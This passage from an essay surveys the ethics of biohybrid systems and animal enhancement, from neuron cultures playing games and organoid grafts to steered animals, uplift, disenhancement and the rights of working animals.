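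In their title, Kagan and colleagues say the neurons "exhibit sentience", meaning that the cells are responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not require the cells to feel anything. Thirty neuroscientists objected in Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Kagan himself told Scientific American that the neurons show no signs of consciousness.

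The result is easy to explain without assuming that the pulses felt like anything. Unpredictable pulses might disrupt the pattern of activity that led to a miss, while regular pulses leave a successful pattern alone. Patterns that led to hits would then last longer than those that led to misses.

Cortical Labs, the Australian company where Kagan works, has since turned the idea into a product, the CL1. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026), and customers can also run code on the company's neurons over the internet. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports a culture size of about 800,000 human neurons on 64 electrodes.

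Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, used 26 cultures to steer a simulated creature toward food on a six-by-six grid. The cultures received a signal indicating whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind, and their activity selected a step forward or a turn. The team tried 1,296 ways of encoding the signal, over 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently produced learning. Using these, cultures that played five short games with rests between them scored 5.6 times as much as a replay of their own spontaneous activity. They also beat a standard AI learning program by 25%, although both had only 150 moves to learn from, which is very little practice for such a program.

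Zhou's team checked that the neurons were responsible for the improvement. It disappeared when they used fluid without cells, and when they scrambled the link between regions of the chip and moves. So the learning is real, but very limited. The cultures improved only from the third game on, and the team avoids the word "memory" for whatever carried over.

Newer projects are larger or look more lifelike. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that a culture has directed a robot dog to a target on a simple map, though slowly and inefficiently. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes 15 linked CL1 units that divided tasks between them. *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a larger rack of 20 units. It holds more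 neurons than Pașca's team removed from each xenocortical mouse, but they are in 20 separate dishes.

The number of neurons is a poor guide to moral status. A cockroach has roughly a million, not many more than a CL1, but they form a brain with specialized regions, connected to eyes, antennae, a gut and six legs. The neurons in a CL1 form a thin layer whose only contact with the world is a few dozen electrodes. Connecting them to a robot dog may make them look more like an animal, but it does not change the layer of cells.

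The cockroach also has something to lose, because it starves if it fails to find food. The cultures get the same nutrients whether or not the paddle hits the ball, and hitting it is the researchers' goal. Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, argues that human goals underlie the behavior of synthetic life forms in general, in a way that is not true of animals. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) lists four traits that J. Lomax Boyd and a colleague have proposed as grounds for moral status in organoids, if there is evidence of subjective experience. One is an evaluative stance, which roughly means that things can be good or bad from the system's own point of view. The Pong and maze results don't show that the cultures have one.

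Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, are more worried. They accept that DishBrain itself may not be conscious, and think it has too few neurons to score highly on one of the main clinical measures of consciousness. But they point out that others have extended the theory Kagan's team chose into a theory of consciousness. In Mark Solms and Friston's version, feelings register whether a system is succeeding in keeping uncertainty down. If that is right, a system trained with bursts of unpredictable noise is being trained with something that would feel bad to it as soon as anything could.

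This is a good argument for caution about one training method but a weak argument that the cultures suffer now, because few researchers would attribute feelings to everything that reduces surprise. Kagan and colleagues have replied to a similar call for precaution that a ban would sacrifice real medical benefits when there is no evidence of consciousness. Milford and colleagues ask only for care as the systems improve, so the two positions are similar. Birch has suggested a workable warning sign for brain organoids. He would treat one as possibly sentient if it grew, or became connected to, a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking. No CL1 has anything like that, but an organoid inside an animal's head might connect to the animal's own brainstem.

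### Two subjects in one skull

Most discussions of neural chimeras ask whether human tissue changes the animal. Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals*, point out that the tissue might itself be a conscious subject. They think present organoids are very unlikely to be conscious and the problem is not pressing. But organoids mature further when grafted into an animal than in a dish, so consciousness is more likely to appear in a graft.

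Until a graft's neurons connect to the host's circuits, the graft, if conscious, would be a separate subject sharing the animal's skull and blood supply. It would receive no signals from the eyes or ears and could not move anything. Some scientists call this an "island of awareness". Watching the animal would not reveal whether the graft was in pain, because the animal's own brain would control its behavior.

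If a rat and the human organoid grafted into it each have moral status, an experiment on 20 such rats would have 40 subjects. Kataoka and colleagues think that if the graft's status were no higher than a rat's, the ordinary rules of animal research could cover both, though researchers would have a stronger reason to use fewer animals. If the graft's status were higher, researchers might be obliged, for its sake, not to kill a rat they would otherwise be free to kill. Andrea Lavazza takes a stricter view, arguing that transplanting a sentient human organoid would violate its dignity. He compares it to connecting a person to a host they could not survive without. Someone who bases moral status on capacities would reply that an organoid that can only feel has no more in common with a person than a mouse has.

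It is much less clear what happens as the two join up. Kataoka and colleagues consider several possibilities:

- One subject disappears and the other expands.
- Both disappear and a new one takes their place.
- Both continue side by side.

Some doubt that a well-connected graft could remain a separate subject. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of unified information processing, and it implies that only the most unified system in the brain is conscious and its parts are not. On this theory, if the graft became part of that system, there would be only one subject to consider. But if the merger ended a subject's existence, pain relief alone would not make the merger harmless.

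The xenocortical mice are the closest real case, since the team has not shown that the human tissue and the mouse's deeper brain work together. If there is any experience in these mice, it more likely belongs to the deeper mouse brain than to the immature human cortex. A researcher who looked only for signs that the mouse was becoming more human could miss the possibility that it is frightened or in pain.

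An enhanced chimera would raise the same question as the rat and the computer. The ability to solve a problem would belong to the host if the graft and host had become one subject, but not if the graft solved the problem and merely passed the answer to the host as a cue.

### What steering takes from an animal

Steering an animal can wrong it even if its moral status stays the same. Andrews told Salon that agency comes in degrees, and that animals under human control can still have good lives if they get to make choices. Farm animals, pets and laboratory animals have lost many choices, but in her view cyborg insects seem to have lost all of them.

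That is an exaggeration, at least for the animals in use today. Steered rats still refused to jump from a dangerous height, and a steered cockroach finds its own way over a stone. The operator takes over the choice of where to go, which is still a great deal to take from a pigeon on a photography flight.

The effect on the animal probably depends on where the current goes. Human patients can describe the difference. In 2009 Michel Desmurget, Angela Sirigu and colleagues reported on people who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating part of the parietal cortex gave patients a strong urge to move an arm or a foot, and a stronger current made them believe they had moved when they had not. Stimulating the premotor cortex made their limbs move, but they denied having moved.

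An implant that works on urges, as Neiry's seems to, might leave a pigeon feeling that it is going where it wants. One that drives the muscles might leave an animal feeling pushed, or unaware that anything is happening. Xu told Salon that controlling a jellyfish resembles the muscle stimulation used in physical therapy. The comparison is reasonable for an animal that probably feels nothing, but physical therapy patients agree to their treatment.

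If only suffering counts, controlling an animal through its urges is the kinder method. But reluctance helps protect an animal. A tired dog lies down or a frightened horse balks, and the handler learns that something is wrong. An implant that makes an animal willing to do what it would otherwise avoid, as Talwar's did with bright open spaces, removes part of that protection, even if the animal never feels forced. This is another reason to doubt Arnason's view that only persons have an interest in freedom.

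In *Counteracting host reactions to synthetic reprogramming in animal forms of artificial life* (2026; abstract quoted in Downes 2026), a paper on rewiring the nervous systems of live animals, Ithai Rabinowitch and three colleagues argue that a reprogrammed animal continues to maintain and regulate itself, which can conflict with the module its designers have added. The conflict could disrupt the module or the animal.

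Backyard Brains sells a kit for steering live cockroaches, which start to ignore the stimulation within minutes. According to Xu and colleagues, the company treats this as a sign that the pulses don't hurt, since animals reportedly do not get used to pain in this way. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some force.

An engineer would treat an insect that stops responding to its implant as a fault to fix, but someone concerned about agency would see the insect regaining some control. Better steering will mean overcoming more of these reactions, so animals could lose more control as the technology improves. An implant that an animal could learn to ignore would be easier to defend morally, though it would steer the animal less reliably.

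### Proposals for biohybrids

In *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024) call for a governance framework designed for biohybrid robots, including some that assemble themselves from interacting cells. They warn that if each discipline waits for the others to act, the consequences may surprise everyone. A separate framework makes sense for self-assembling robots, which may not resemble any animal that existing rules were written for. It would be less useful for a steered cockroach, because its possible pain raises the same problem whatever the field is called.

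Xu and colleagues make more concrete proposals. They want journals to require a short ethics statement for research on invertebrates, covering:

- why the research is needed, and why no alternative to animals would do
- how many animals the researchers used, and how they tried to replace animals, use fewer and cause less harm
- the costs to the animals, set against the benefits to others
- the potential benefits, in terms that the public can understand

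Their account of their own work shows how such a statement might read. They used no more than ten jellyfish in any experiment, and attached the controller with a wooden pin because glue damaged more tissue. The hole healed within a day of the pin's removal. They watched for excess mucus, a sign of stress in jellyfish, and saw none. They could not use anesthetics because these stopped the animals from swimming. They did not test for stress at the molecular level, so they could have missed a milder reaction.

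Using fewer animals can conflict with getting strong evidence. One team planned to use video of four jellyfish in the sea, but two of the videos could not be used to measure speed. Instead of testing more animals, the researchers reported results for two, too few for statistical significance. That spared some jellyfish but produced weaker evidence than planned. If a later team has to repeat the work, the total number of jellyfish used could end up higher.

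Xu and colleagues also recommend more research on pain in invertebrates, although it may mean hurting some of them. They consider this a lesser evil than continuing to experiment in ignorance. Their argument is persuasive for insects, because people already use them in enormous numbers and even a small improvement in handling could prevent a lot of suffering. Such research is also a better guide than public disgust. The team notes that steered cockroaches and jellyfish have drawn complaints, while a robot made with muscle from sea slugs, which do have pain receptors, drew little criticism.

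The same reasoning supports caution about releasing jellyfish as ocean monitors. Swallowing a jellyfish with its electronics could harm a sea turtle, even if the jellyfish itself cannot be harmed. Xu and colleagues therefore want tests lasting days or weeks, and less polluting materials, before anyone uses the animals on a large scale. They also note that a lost underwater vehicle could leave far more waste in the sea than a swarm of jellyfish, so jellyfish could still be the better choice.

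## Does enhancement help or wrong the animal?

In David Brin's novels, uplift is such a large gift that the uplifted species repays it with a very long period of service. Some writers think people owe uplift to animals and should ask for nothing in return. Their critics expect it to harm the animals or serve only human purposes. Each side may be right about different cases. A laboratory could even help an animal by improving its mind, then wrong the animal by how it was treated afterwards.

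### The case for uplift

George Dvorsky (2006), a futurist who also favors enhancing humans, makes the boldest case. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will use biotechnology to give themselves better health, longer lives and greater intelligence.
2. Some animals have a strong claim to count as persons, and the animal rights movement is widening people's moral concern to include them.
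3. It would be hypocritical for people to enhance only themselves and leave these animals behind.
4. So people ought to enhance these animals too.

Dvorsky wants uplifted animals to govern their own lives and eventually take part in politics alongside humans. He says they would gain "everything that we have come to value as a species". But these are things humans value, and withholding them from chimpanzees is hypocritical only if chimpanzees would also benefit from them.

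The bioethicist Sarah Chan (2009), in *Should we enhance animals?*, claims that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals. Someone who thinks human enhancement is optional can accept this and conclude that animal enhancement is optional too. In a later talk published online by the University of Oxford, Chan leans toward unitarianism, which implies that enhancement changes an animal's interests but not its moral status. She notes that someone who acquires a bicycle gains an interest in owning a pump but not a higher moral status. If she is right, the useful questions are whether an animal is better off with its new interests and whether anyone will satisfy them.

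Enhancement is easiest to defend when it solves a problem the animal already has. In a 2018 paper summarized on PhilArchive, Yasha Rohwer argues that people have a duty to enhance the minds of some small Australian marsupials, though other considerations could outweigh it. People caused the marsupials' problem by bringing foxes and cats to Australia, and ecologists suspect that the marsupials' behavior is too inflexible to cope with these predators. A marsupial that learned to avoid foxes would be better off by its own standards, since it could go on living as a marsupial.

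Eze Paez and Pablo Magaña make a democratic case for uplift. Democratic decisions affect animals everywhere, but animals have no control over them, so people can easily discount their interests. Some writers want to redesign political institutions to represent animals better, but Paez and Magaña think this strategy fails. However, an uplifted chimpanzee might no longer want what ordinary chimpanzees want, and so might represent them no better than a human would.

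### For whose sake?

Arguments from fairness tend to assume that an animal's life can never be as good as a human's. Michael Hauskeller questions this assumption in *Do Animals Have a Bad Life?* (2018). A pigeon that eats, flies and raises its young does not seem to lack anything it wants. A defender of uplift could reply that a child who never learned to read might not miss books either. But the child lives among people who read, so she would have a use for reading all her life. An uplifted chimpanzee would need a society in which its new abilities were useful, and nobody has proposed a realistic way to provide one.

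In *Inquiring into Animal Enhancement*, Simone Bateman and her colleagues find the claim that animals are being "enhanced" extremely ambiguous, because other parties' interests drive the changes. Higher milk yield benefits the dairy but may do nothing for the cow. Enhancement for work could still be good for some animals, since a rescue dog with a better memory might enjoy its searches more, but anyone claiming such a benefit has to show it separately from the benefit to people.

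The research can also do harm even if it produces a more capable animal. Most of the monkeys with the human MCPH1 gene did not survive to be tested. Some research would make the animal ill on purpose. Arnason gives the example of NOTCH2NL, three genes that seem to help explain why human brains are so large and may also make people more susceptible to some neurological disorders. Researchers who put these genes into monkeys to study such a disorder might give them both the disorder and more human-like brains.

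Enhancement might also isolate an animal. Arnason mentions the danger that monkeys with human-like brains would become outcasts among both humans and monkeys, and might suffer from greater awareness of their position and fate. *Human-animal chimeras for vaccine development* raises the possibility that a chimera with human feelings would feel oppressed in its cage and be unable to communicate its anguish. A laboratory could enhance several monkeys and house them together for company, but this would put more enhanced monkeys in cages.

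Phillip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy have turned the worry about being trapped into an argument about human dignity. They say that putting the physical basis of human capacities into an animal's body, where those capacities could barely function, would be even worse than what a torturer or slaveholder does. The torturer stops people from using their capacities, whereas the maker of the chimera would diminish or eliminate the capacities themselves. Robert Streiffer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chimeras, answers that the researchers would eliminate nothing, because the animal either gains these capacities from the human cells or never had them. It would still be wrong to give an animal such capacities and then prevent it from using them, but that is an objection to how people treat the animal afterwards.

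### Is a higher moral status good for its bearer?

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas asks whether a higher moral status would itself be good for an animal, apart from its new abilities, if enhancement did raise that status. In a talk published online by the University of Oxford, he treats moral status as a measure of how strong and secure a being's basic moral rights are, and considers several ways it might matter to the being that has it.

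One is protection. A legal right to run your own life makes it less likely that you will lose control of it, at least where people tend to obey the law. A government could abolish that right and leave your interest in freedom as strong as ever, so it is easy to see what the right adds. Douglas thinks moral rights work differently:

1. Having a certain kind of interest in something is enough to give a being a moral right to it.
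2. So nobody can remove the moral right and leave the interest in place.
3. The comparison that matters in practice is therefore between having both the interest and the right, and having neither.
4. Which of these is better depends mainly on whether the underlying capacity is good or bad to have.

He illustrates this with two imaginary pigs. One gains the ability to enjoy natural beauty, and with it an interest in seeing some and perhaps a right not to be deprived of it. This pig is better off, at least in one way. The other gains the ability to feel humiliated, and perhaps a right not to be humiliated, but is worse off. The new rights make the first pig's pleasure a little more likely and the second pig's humiliation a little less likely, but they are not what makes the change good or bad.

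Higher moral status could also be bad for the animal that has it, much as a needy disposition is. Douglas suspects that many people would rather suffer pain from a natural accident than the same pain from someone's deliberate act. One explanation is that violating a right adds a further harm to the pain. If so, a being with more rights can be harmed in more ways and is harder for others to avoid harming. Douglas imagines that all pigs acquire something like a person's right to self-determination while factory farms go on treating them exactly as they do now. The pigs would plausibly be worse off than before.

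Finally, moral status might be good in itself, as many people think friendship and knowledge are. Douglas finds no convincing argument for this. When people say that dignity is necessary for a decent life, they probably mean being treated with dignity, which a high status does not guarantee. An animal that cannot think about its own status cannot gain self-respect from it. Douglas also imagines learning that chimpanzees definitely have full moral status, in a case where they would be treated as if they did anyway. He doesn't feel strongly that we should be glad for them.

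His later chapter, *Is Moral Status Good for You?*, also considers the possibility that having moral status means receiving a valuable kind of recognition. This view fits badly with the idea that status depends on a being's own features, since an enhanced monkey could then have a high status that nobody recognized.

Douglas tentatively concludes that a rise in status is a reason against an enhancement, though a good enough new capacity could outweigh it. This reason is probably weak. People may prefer accidental pain to deliberate cruelty because the cruelty is insulting or frightening, but a pig that did not know it had rights would not feel insulted. Douglas himself says that most people care much more about avoiding pain than about whether the pain violates their rights. His argument also applies awkwardly to a laboratory that both enhances a pig and decides how it will live, because the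 laboratory cannot treat the violation of the pig's rights as a misfortune that may or may not happen.

### Treating the animal as before

Streiffer instead thinks the wrong lies in how people treat the animal afterward. He sees nothing objectionable in raising an animal's moral status if people then give it everything it is owed. Nor would this diminish human moral status. Every birth adds another being with that status, and nobody thinks that having children devalues other people.

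A hypothetical case shows how his position differs from the alternatives. A monkey would have had a life worth 20 on some scale of well-being. Researchers turn it into a person and give it a somewhat better cage, so that its life is worth 30, but a being with its new status is entitled to a life worth at least 80. The numbers are invented, but Streiffer does distinguish the four views.

| View | Is the enhancement objectionable from the monkey's point of view? |
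|---|---|
| Millian | No, because a higher status is always worth having |
| No-Enhancing | Yes, because raising an individual's status is always objectionable |
| Instrumentalist, nonmoral baseline | No, because 30 is more than 20 |
| Instrumentalist, moral baseline | Yes, because 30 is less than 80 |

The first view takes its name from John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates unsatisfied than a pig satisfied. Streiffer rejects it because a miserable life with few prospects could be worse than a contented pig's. He points out that Mill himself thought some people were so unhappy that they would be better off trading places with almost anyone. Streiffer also rejects the No-Enhancing view, because a well-treated person who used to be a monkey would have nothing to complain about.

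To choose between the other two, he compares the monkey to an underpaid worker. An employer cannot defend unjustly low wages by saying that the worker would be even poorer without the job, and researchers cannot defend a monkey's cage by saying that it used to have a worse one. The comparison is sound about the cage, though it also shows that an animal can be wronged without being made worse off. The monkey might reasonably be glad of the enhancement and still have a serious complaint against the people who enhanced it.

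This makes such research close to self-defeating, as Arnason remarked about giving research animals self-consciousness. Scientists experiment on animals largely because the experiments would be unethical on people, and they lose that justification once an animal becomes a person. Streiffer adds that if an experiment were gentle enough to perform on a person, scientists studying humans would do better to use ordinary humans, who are better models and could consent. Using the chimera instead would arguably exploit it.

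Some questions, such as how a nonhuman brain could acquire language, cannot be answered by studying ordinary humans. But a scientist whose experiment gave an animal personhood would still need to treat it as a person, and Streiffer asks what kind of life anyone proposes to provide for it. The argument is weaker for animals that fall short of personhood. If moral status rises by degrees, a modest enhancement gives the animal a somewhat stronger moral claim without ruling out every experiment, and the researchers might carry on as before.

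### Altering an animal and creating one

The 20 in the example above represented the life the monkey would have had without enhancement. Some enhanced animals have no such life to compare with, because without enhancement they would never have existed.

| Method | Example | Could the same animal have lived unaltered? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating on a living animal | Hampson's monkeys | Yes |
| Altering an embryo | The MCPH1 monkeys | Probably |
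| Determining which animal comes into existence | A monkey cloned from an altered cell | Almost certainly not |

The last method may become more common in monkeys. Gene editing in an embryo often changes only some of its cells. Scientists can fix this in mice by breeding the edited animals, but monkeys take too long to breed. Arnason describes a solution in which scientists alter a cell in a dish, check it, and then clone a monkey from it.

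Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. For the cloned monkey, it runs:

1. An act harms an individual only if it makes that individual worse off than it would otherwise have been.
2. Without the cloning, this monkey would not have existed.
3. If its life is worth living, it is no worse off than if it had never existed.
4. So the cloning did not harm it.

This conclusion does not help the laboratory much. The third step fails if the monkey's life contains more misery than good, as a life with a serious brain disorder might. Even if its life is worth living, the argument applies only to the act that created it. A three-year-old monkey already exists when someone decides whether to operate on it, so the operation can make it worse off. Even if researchers would never have made the monkey without being able to operate on it, that would not give them a right to operate, just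 as a parent who had a child only to get a kidney donor would not gain a right to the kidney.

Many people also think that it can be wrong to create a being even if doing so harms nobody. Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who has a baby and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given it a better start. She has therefore not made this baby worse off, but she still seems to have had a reason to wait. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that could clone either of two monkeys has a reason to choose the one whose clone would have the better life.

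Altering an embryo is harder to classify. If an individual could not have existed with different genes, adding even one gene produces a new animal, and the puzzle applies. Most people would say that adding one gene among thousands leaves the embryo the same individual, so the change can make its later life better or worse.

### Taking away the capacity to suffer

If enhancement risks giving an animal more ways to suffer, reducing its capacities might do it good. Ethicists call this disenhancement, and the standard example is blind chickens. Monsó and Hintze's *For their own good?* describes an experiment from the 1980s that compared genetically blind chickens with sighted ones. The blind birds moved and interacted less, so they were less prone to peck out each other's feathers or eat each other. They also laid more and bigger eggs on less feed.

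Anyone who cares only about reducing suffering seems to have a good reason to prefer blind chickens. According to the Online Ethics Center, the philosopher Paul Thompson accepts that disenhancement looks acceptable under many theories of animal ethics, especially since industrial farming is so hard to change. He nonetheless thinks people's revulsion should be taken seriously, because it may reflect beliefs about human virtue. On this account, blinding chickens is wrong because of the disrespect it shows in the people who do it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that blindness is worse for a chicken that would otherwise lose its feathers.

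Adam Shriver, the ethicist who discussed Neiry's cows, has proposed a more targeted change. Pain seems to have two parts, which may depend on different areas of the brain. One conveys where the pain is and how strong it is, and the other makes it unpleasant. Shriver suggests genetically altering farm animals to reduce or remove the unpleasantness. He would prefer a vegan world, but doesn't expect one soon and thinks the altered animals would be better off than farm animals are now. (Extra NR2B, which made mice more sensitive to lasting pain, is a change in the opposite direction.)

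Monsó and Hintze agree that the altered animals would be better off than today's. They object that these animals could never have a really good life, and ask readers to imagine Wilbur, a pig that can no longer have any unpleasant feelings. They grant that he could still detect injuries and learn to avoid them, which may be generous, since people born unable to feel pain often struggle to survive. Even so, they think he would lose a good deal:

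- Some pleasures may depend on the possibility of frustration. Becoming absorbed in a difficult task is one, because a task that could never frustrate anyone is hardly a challenge.
- His friendships would be shallow, since he could not miss a companion or make up after a quarrel.
- He might stop caring for others. In one experiment, rats on an anti-anxiety drug were far less likely to free a trapped rat, although they still opened a container to get chocolate.
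- He would never protest. Farm animals sometimes refuse to cooperate, fight back or escape, and Monsó and Hintze regard this as a way of having a say in their own treatment.

The point about pleasure is speculative, as they recognize, and a philosopher who values only pleasant experience might not mind the shallow friendships. Shriver considers it a benefit that altered cows might not be distressed when farmers take their calves. The point about protest is the strongest because it applies even if only suffering matters. As with an implant that stops an animal from balking, the keepers would get no warning of harm and would have less reason to improve the pen.

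The disagreement is mostly about which pig to compare Wilbur with. Monsó and Hintze choose a pig in a much better environment, and Shriver chooses a pig on a present-day farm. Shriver's comparison is more realistic for most pigs alive now. But Monsó and Hintze were writing about where research money should go, and money spent on changing pigs cannot be spent on changing farms. Breeders can avoid part of the dispute with narrower changes, such as breeding cattle without horns, which spares calves a painful operation without altering their feelings.

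The non-identity problem applies here too. If a breeder chooses blind parents, their blind chicks could not have been born sighted, so blindness has not made them worse off. Monsó and Hintze set this problem aside by supposing that Wilbur is already an embryo when somebody alters him, so he does lose something he would have had. Using a similar change to make an animal content with its job raises further problems in the ethics of work.

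### Does a better mind suffer more?

Douglas's two pigs suggest that there is no general answer, because a new ability can bring a new pleasure or a new misery. Living in a laboratory makes the misery more likely. Monsó and Hintze use a model from psychology in which people become bored when their skills exceed the challenges they face, and anxious when the challenges exceed their skills. Enhancing a monkey raises its skills, so if its cage stays the same, it should become more bored with each successful enhancement. Zoos often give animals puzzle boxes that they have to solve to get food. An enhanced monkey would need harder ones, but it might enjoy them more than an ordinary monkey could. The same enhancement could therefore make its life better or worse, depending on what its keepers provide.

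Understanding can also make pain easier to bear, as Judith Jarvis Thomson observed of adults who can think past it. But an animal would have to understand quite a lot to get much of this comfort, probably including what its keepers tell it about a procedure. Remembering the last injection requires much less. An enhancement that improved a monkey's memory but not its understanding could therefore make it dread the next injection without reassuring it, and most enhancements so far have been to memory.

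This worry applies only partly to the mice with extra NR2B, because they also lost their fear faster once the shocks stopped. That would help a pet that had one bad visit to the vet much more than a laboratory animal whose procedures continued.

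## What is owed to a being made for work?

Sam, a golden Labrador, sniffs out dry rot in Britain's stately homes. His trainer found him in a rescue center after a family had given him up for being too boisterous, and says that Sam lives for the work, for praise and for the occasional doughnut. People who work with animals often say this sort of thing, and it suits them to believe it. Cochrane (2019), in *Good Work for Animals*, thinks they are sometimes right. He sets three conditions for work that is good for an animal and not merely harmless:

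- The animal enjoys it, partly because it can use and develop its skills.
- The animal has some say in what it does.
- Society values the animal as a worker.

Cochrane's reason for the last condition is that people tend to abuse animals they regard as tools, and are more likely to give health care and retirement to animals whose contribution they recognize. On this view, the condition can matter for Sam even though he is unaware of his reputation.

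For the first condition, Cochrane cites a 2004 experiment in which Kristin Hagen and Donald Broom trained heifers to press a panel for food. They reacted more strongly than heifers that got the food without doing the task, so they may have enjoyed the achievement as well as the reward. Cochrane also says that carrying messages can develop a pigeon's skill at navigation. Neiry's pigeons do similar work, but they follow an operator's commands or a preset route instead of navigating themselves, so they miss the part of the job most likely to be good for them.

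### Rights at work

Blattner writes in *Should Animals Have a Right to Work?* that philosophers such as Cochrane have argued that working animals should have rights to pay, safe conditions, medical care, retirement and collective bargaining. Human representatives trained to read the animals' behavior would do the bargaining. Since a dog can't spend money, its employer could set its pay aside for vet bills and old age. Some societies already give police or military animals a pension.

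In *Labour Entitlements for Labouring Farm Animals* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Einat Albin proposes protecting farm animals through labor law without first making them legal persons. Labor law already covers some people who are not employees. A 2007 Israeli law, for example, protects people with disabilities who work as part of their rehabilitation, although they have no employment contract. Albin thinks legislators could likewise give farm animals entitlements to safety, rest and retirement because of the work they do. Such rules would cost employers money, which Albin considers a benefit because it might lead the meat industry to reconsider its size.

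Similar rules would be awkward for Neiry, because a limit on working hours would remove a selling point of its pigeon drones, which is that they never need recharging. Retirement is also more complicated for a pigeon with electrodes in its brain than for Sam, who needs little more than a comfortable home. Somebody has to watch for infection or device failure for the rest of the bird's life, and the company that implanted the device is the obvious choice.

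Blattner worries that talk of workers' rights could make matters worse. Critics such as Zipporah Weisberg say that calling animals workers glosses over how little choice they have, and the public might come to think of exploited animals as "happy workers". Blattner also notes that an owner has access to an animal's labor by default, whereas an employer needs a human worker's agreement. For a human, even a pleasant job is forced labor if the worker cannot refuse it or leave, and she argues that animals also have a right to be free from forced labor. The book she edited with Kendra Coulter and Will Kymlicka, *Animal Labour* (2020), begins by asking what kinds of relationships, if any, animals want to have with people.

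### Reading an animal's willingness

The usual objection to making animals work is that they cannot consent. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, agree that they cannot, but for an unusual reason. A dog often knows enough about a walk to decide whether it wants one, but it cannot consent because consenting means intentionally waiving a right, and a dog has no idea that it has rights.

They propose relying on assent instead, meaning behavior that shows an animal wants something or is willing to go along with it. Struggling, hiding and refusing to move are ways of dissenting. Assent can make it permissible to involve an animal in something that would otherwise violate its right to run its own life, under these conditions:

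1. The animal has a real opportunity to refuse.
2. Nobody obtains its cooperation by threatening violence or deprivation.
3. It understands enough about what it is agreeing to.

They also require stronger evidence of assent when more is at stake. A dog that merely tolerates stroking may have assented to it, but tolerating work is not enough to show assent.

People may sometimes override an animal's refusal. Pepper and Healey think a man may catch a stray cat and have it vaccinated against a deadly virus, however hard it struggles, because the cat cannot understand the danger. But the man acts for the cat's sake, while an employer who drags a reluctant dog to work is usually not acting for the dog's.

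Sam does fairly well by this test. His training was hunting for scented toys, which his trainer says he loved, and he can presumably lie down when he has had enough. Cochrane would also choose only animals that like human company and enjoy solving problems. So the reply to the consent objection is good, provided that someone pays attention to the animal and lets it refuse.

Pepper herself doubts that this is enough to justify work. In Justice Everywhere's *Is it Wrong to Make Animals Work for Us?*, she argues that a dog can be enthusiastic about each task without consenting to the role. She thinks the breeding, training and habituation behind most animal work replace the animal's own purposes with human ones. She is right that eagerness on one morning doesn't show that a dog should spend its life this way. But it is less clear that all work replaces the animal's purposes. Sam wants to find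 the smell that leads his trainer to the rot, and a Labrador without a job would probably look for things to sniff anyway.

### An animal enhanced for its job

Suppose a company improves a search dog's memory so that it can learn the layout of a whole building. If the dog remains well short of being a person, the company's duties change in degree. The dog may get bored sooner and so need more varied work. It may also understand the work better, which would make its assent better evidence that it is willing and its refusal harder to dismiss as confusion.

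Becoming a person would change much more. Cochrane says that making animals do work they haven't chosen is not morally equivalent to slavery, because most animals cannot form and revise a plan for their lives. If the enhancement gave the dog that ability, this defense would fail and the company would own a slave. The company would have to ask for the dog's consent, accept a refusal and let the dog leave.

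A company also cannot defend itself by saying that it made the animal for the job. Cochrane's example is the Beltsville pigs, which received a growth hormone gene as embryos so that they would grow bigger, leaner and faster. The pigs were very good at producing meat, but they had severe organ and joint damage. A design can make an animal good at its job and still harm it, and the maker who chose the design is responsible for the harm.

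### Why a stimulated reward spoils the evidence

When a sled dog pulls toward its harness, people infer that it likes to run. The inference works because a dog that hated running would behave differently. An implant can remove that difference. Talwar's rats, which were rewarded with electrical pulses to the brain, went into bright open spaces they would normally avoid. Someone who saw only their behavior might have concluded that they liked bright places.

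An implant that rewards a dog for working can make its eagerness much weaker evidence that it likes its job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a handler thinks a dog is equally likely to like or dislike its job. A dog that likes the job runs to the van on 90% of mornings, and a dog that dislikes it does so on 20%, perhaps hoping for a treat. If the dog runs to the van, the chance that it likes the job rises from 50% to 90 in 110, or about 82%. Now suppose an implant rewards every run to the van, so that the figures become 95% and 90%. Running to the van then raises the chance only to 95 in 185, or about 51%, so the handler learns almost nothing about whether the dog likes its job, even though the dog seems more eager.

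Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Humanizing Animals*, imagines uplifted animals that get a jolt of dopamine whenever they obey a command. He notes that a pat on the head does something similar for a dog, and asks whether people aren't also controlled by their own reward circuits. Treats do make a dog's cooperation weaker evidence that it is willing, and a very hungry dog's cooperation is little evidence at all. But a full dog loses interest in treats and a frightened dog often ignores them, so reluctance can still show. Brain stimulation can override even an urgent need. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janice Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive.

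An animal can want something without enjoying it, so an animal that wants to do its work may not enjoy the work. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that stimulating the hypothalamus of rats made them eat more, but their facial reactions to the taste showed no more pleasure than before. A cow whose implant restores her appetite may likewise eat without enjoying her food more. Neiry says that a pigeon "wants" to fly where its operator chooses, but that is little evidence that the flight is good for the bird.

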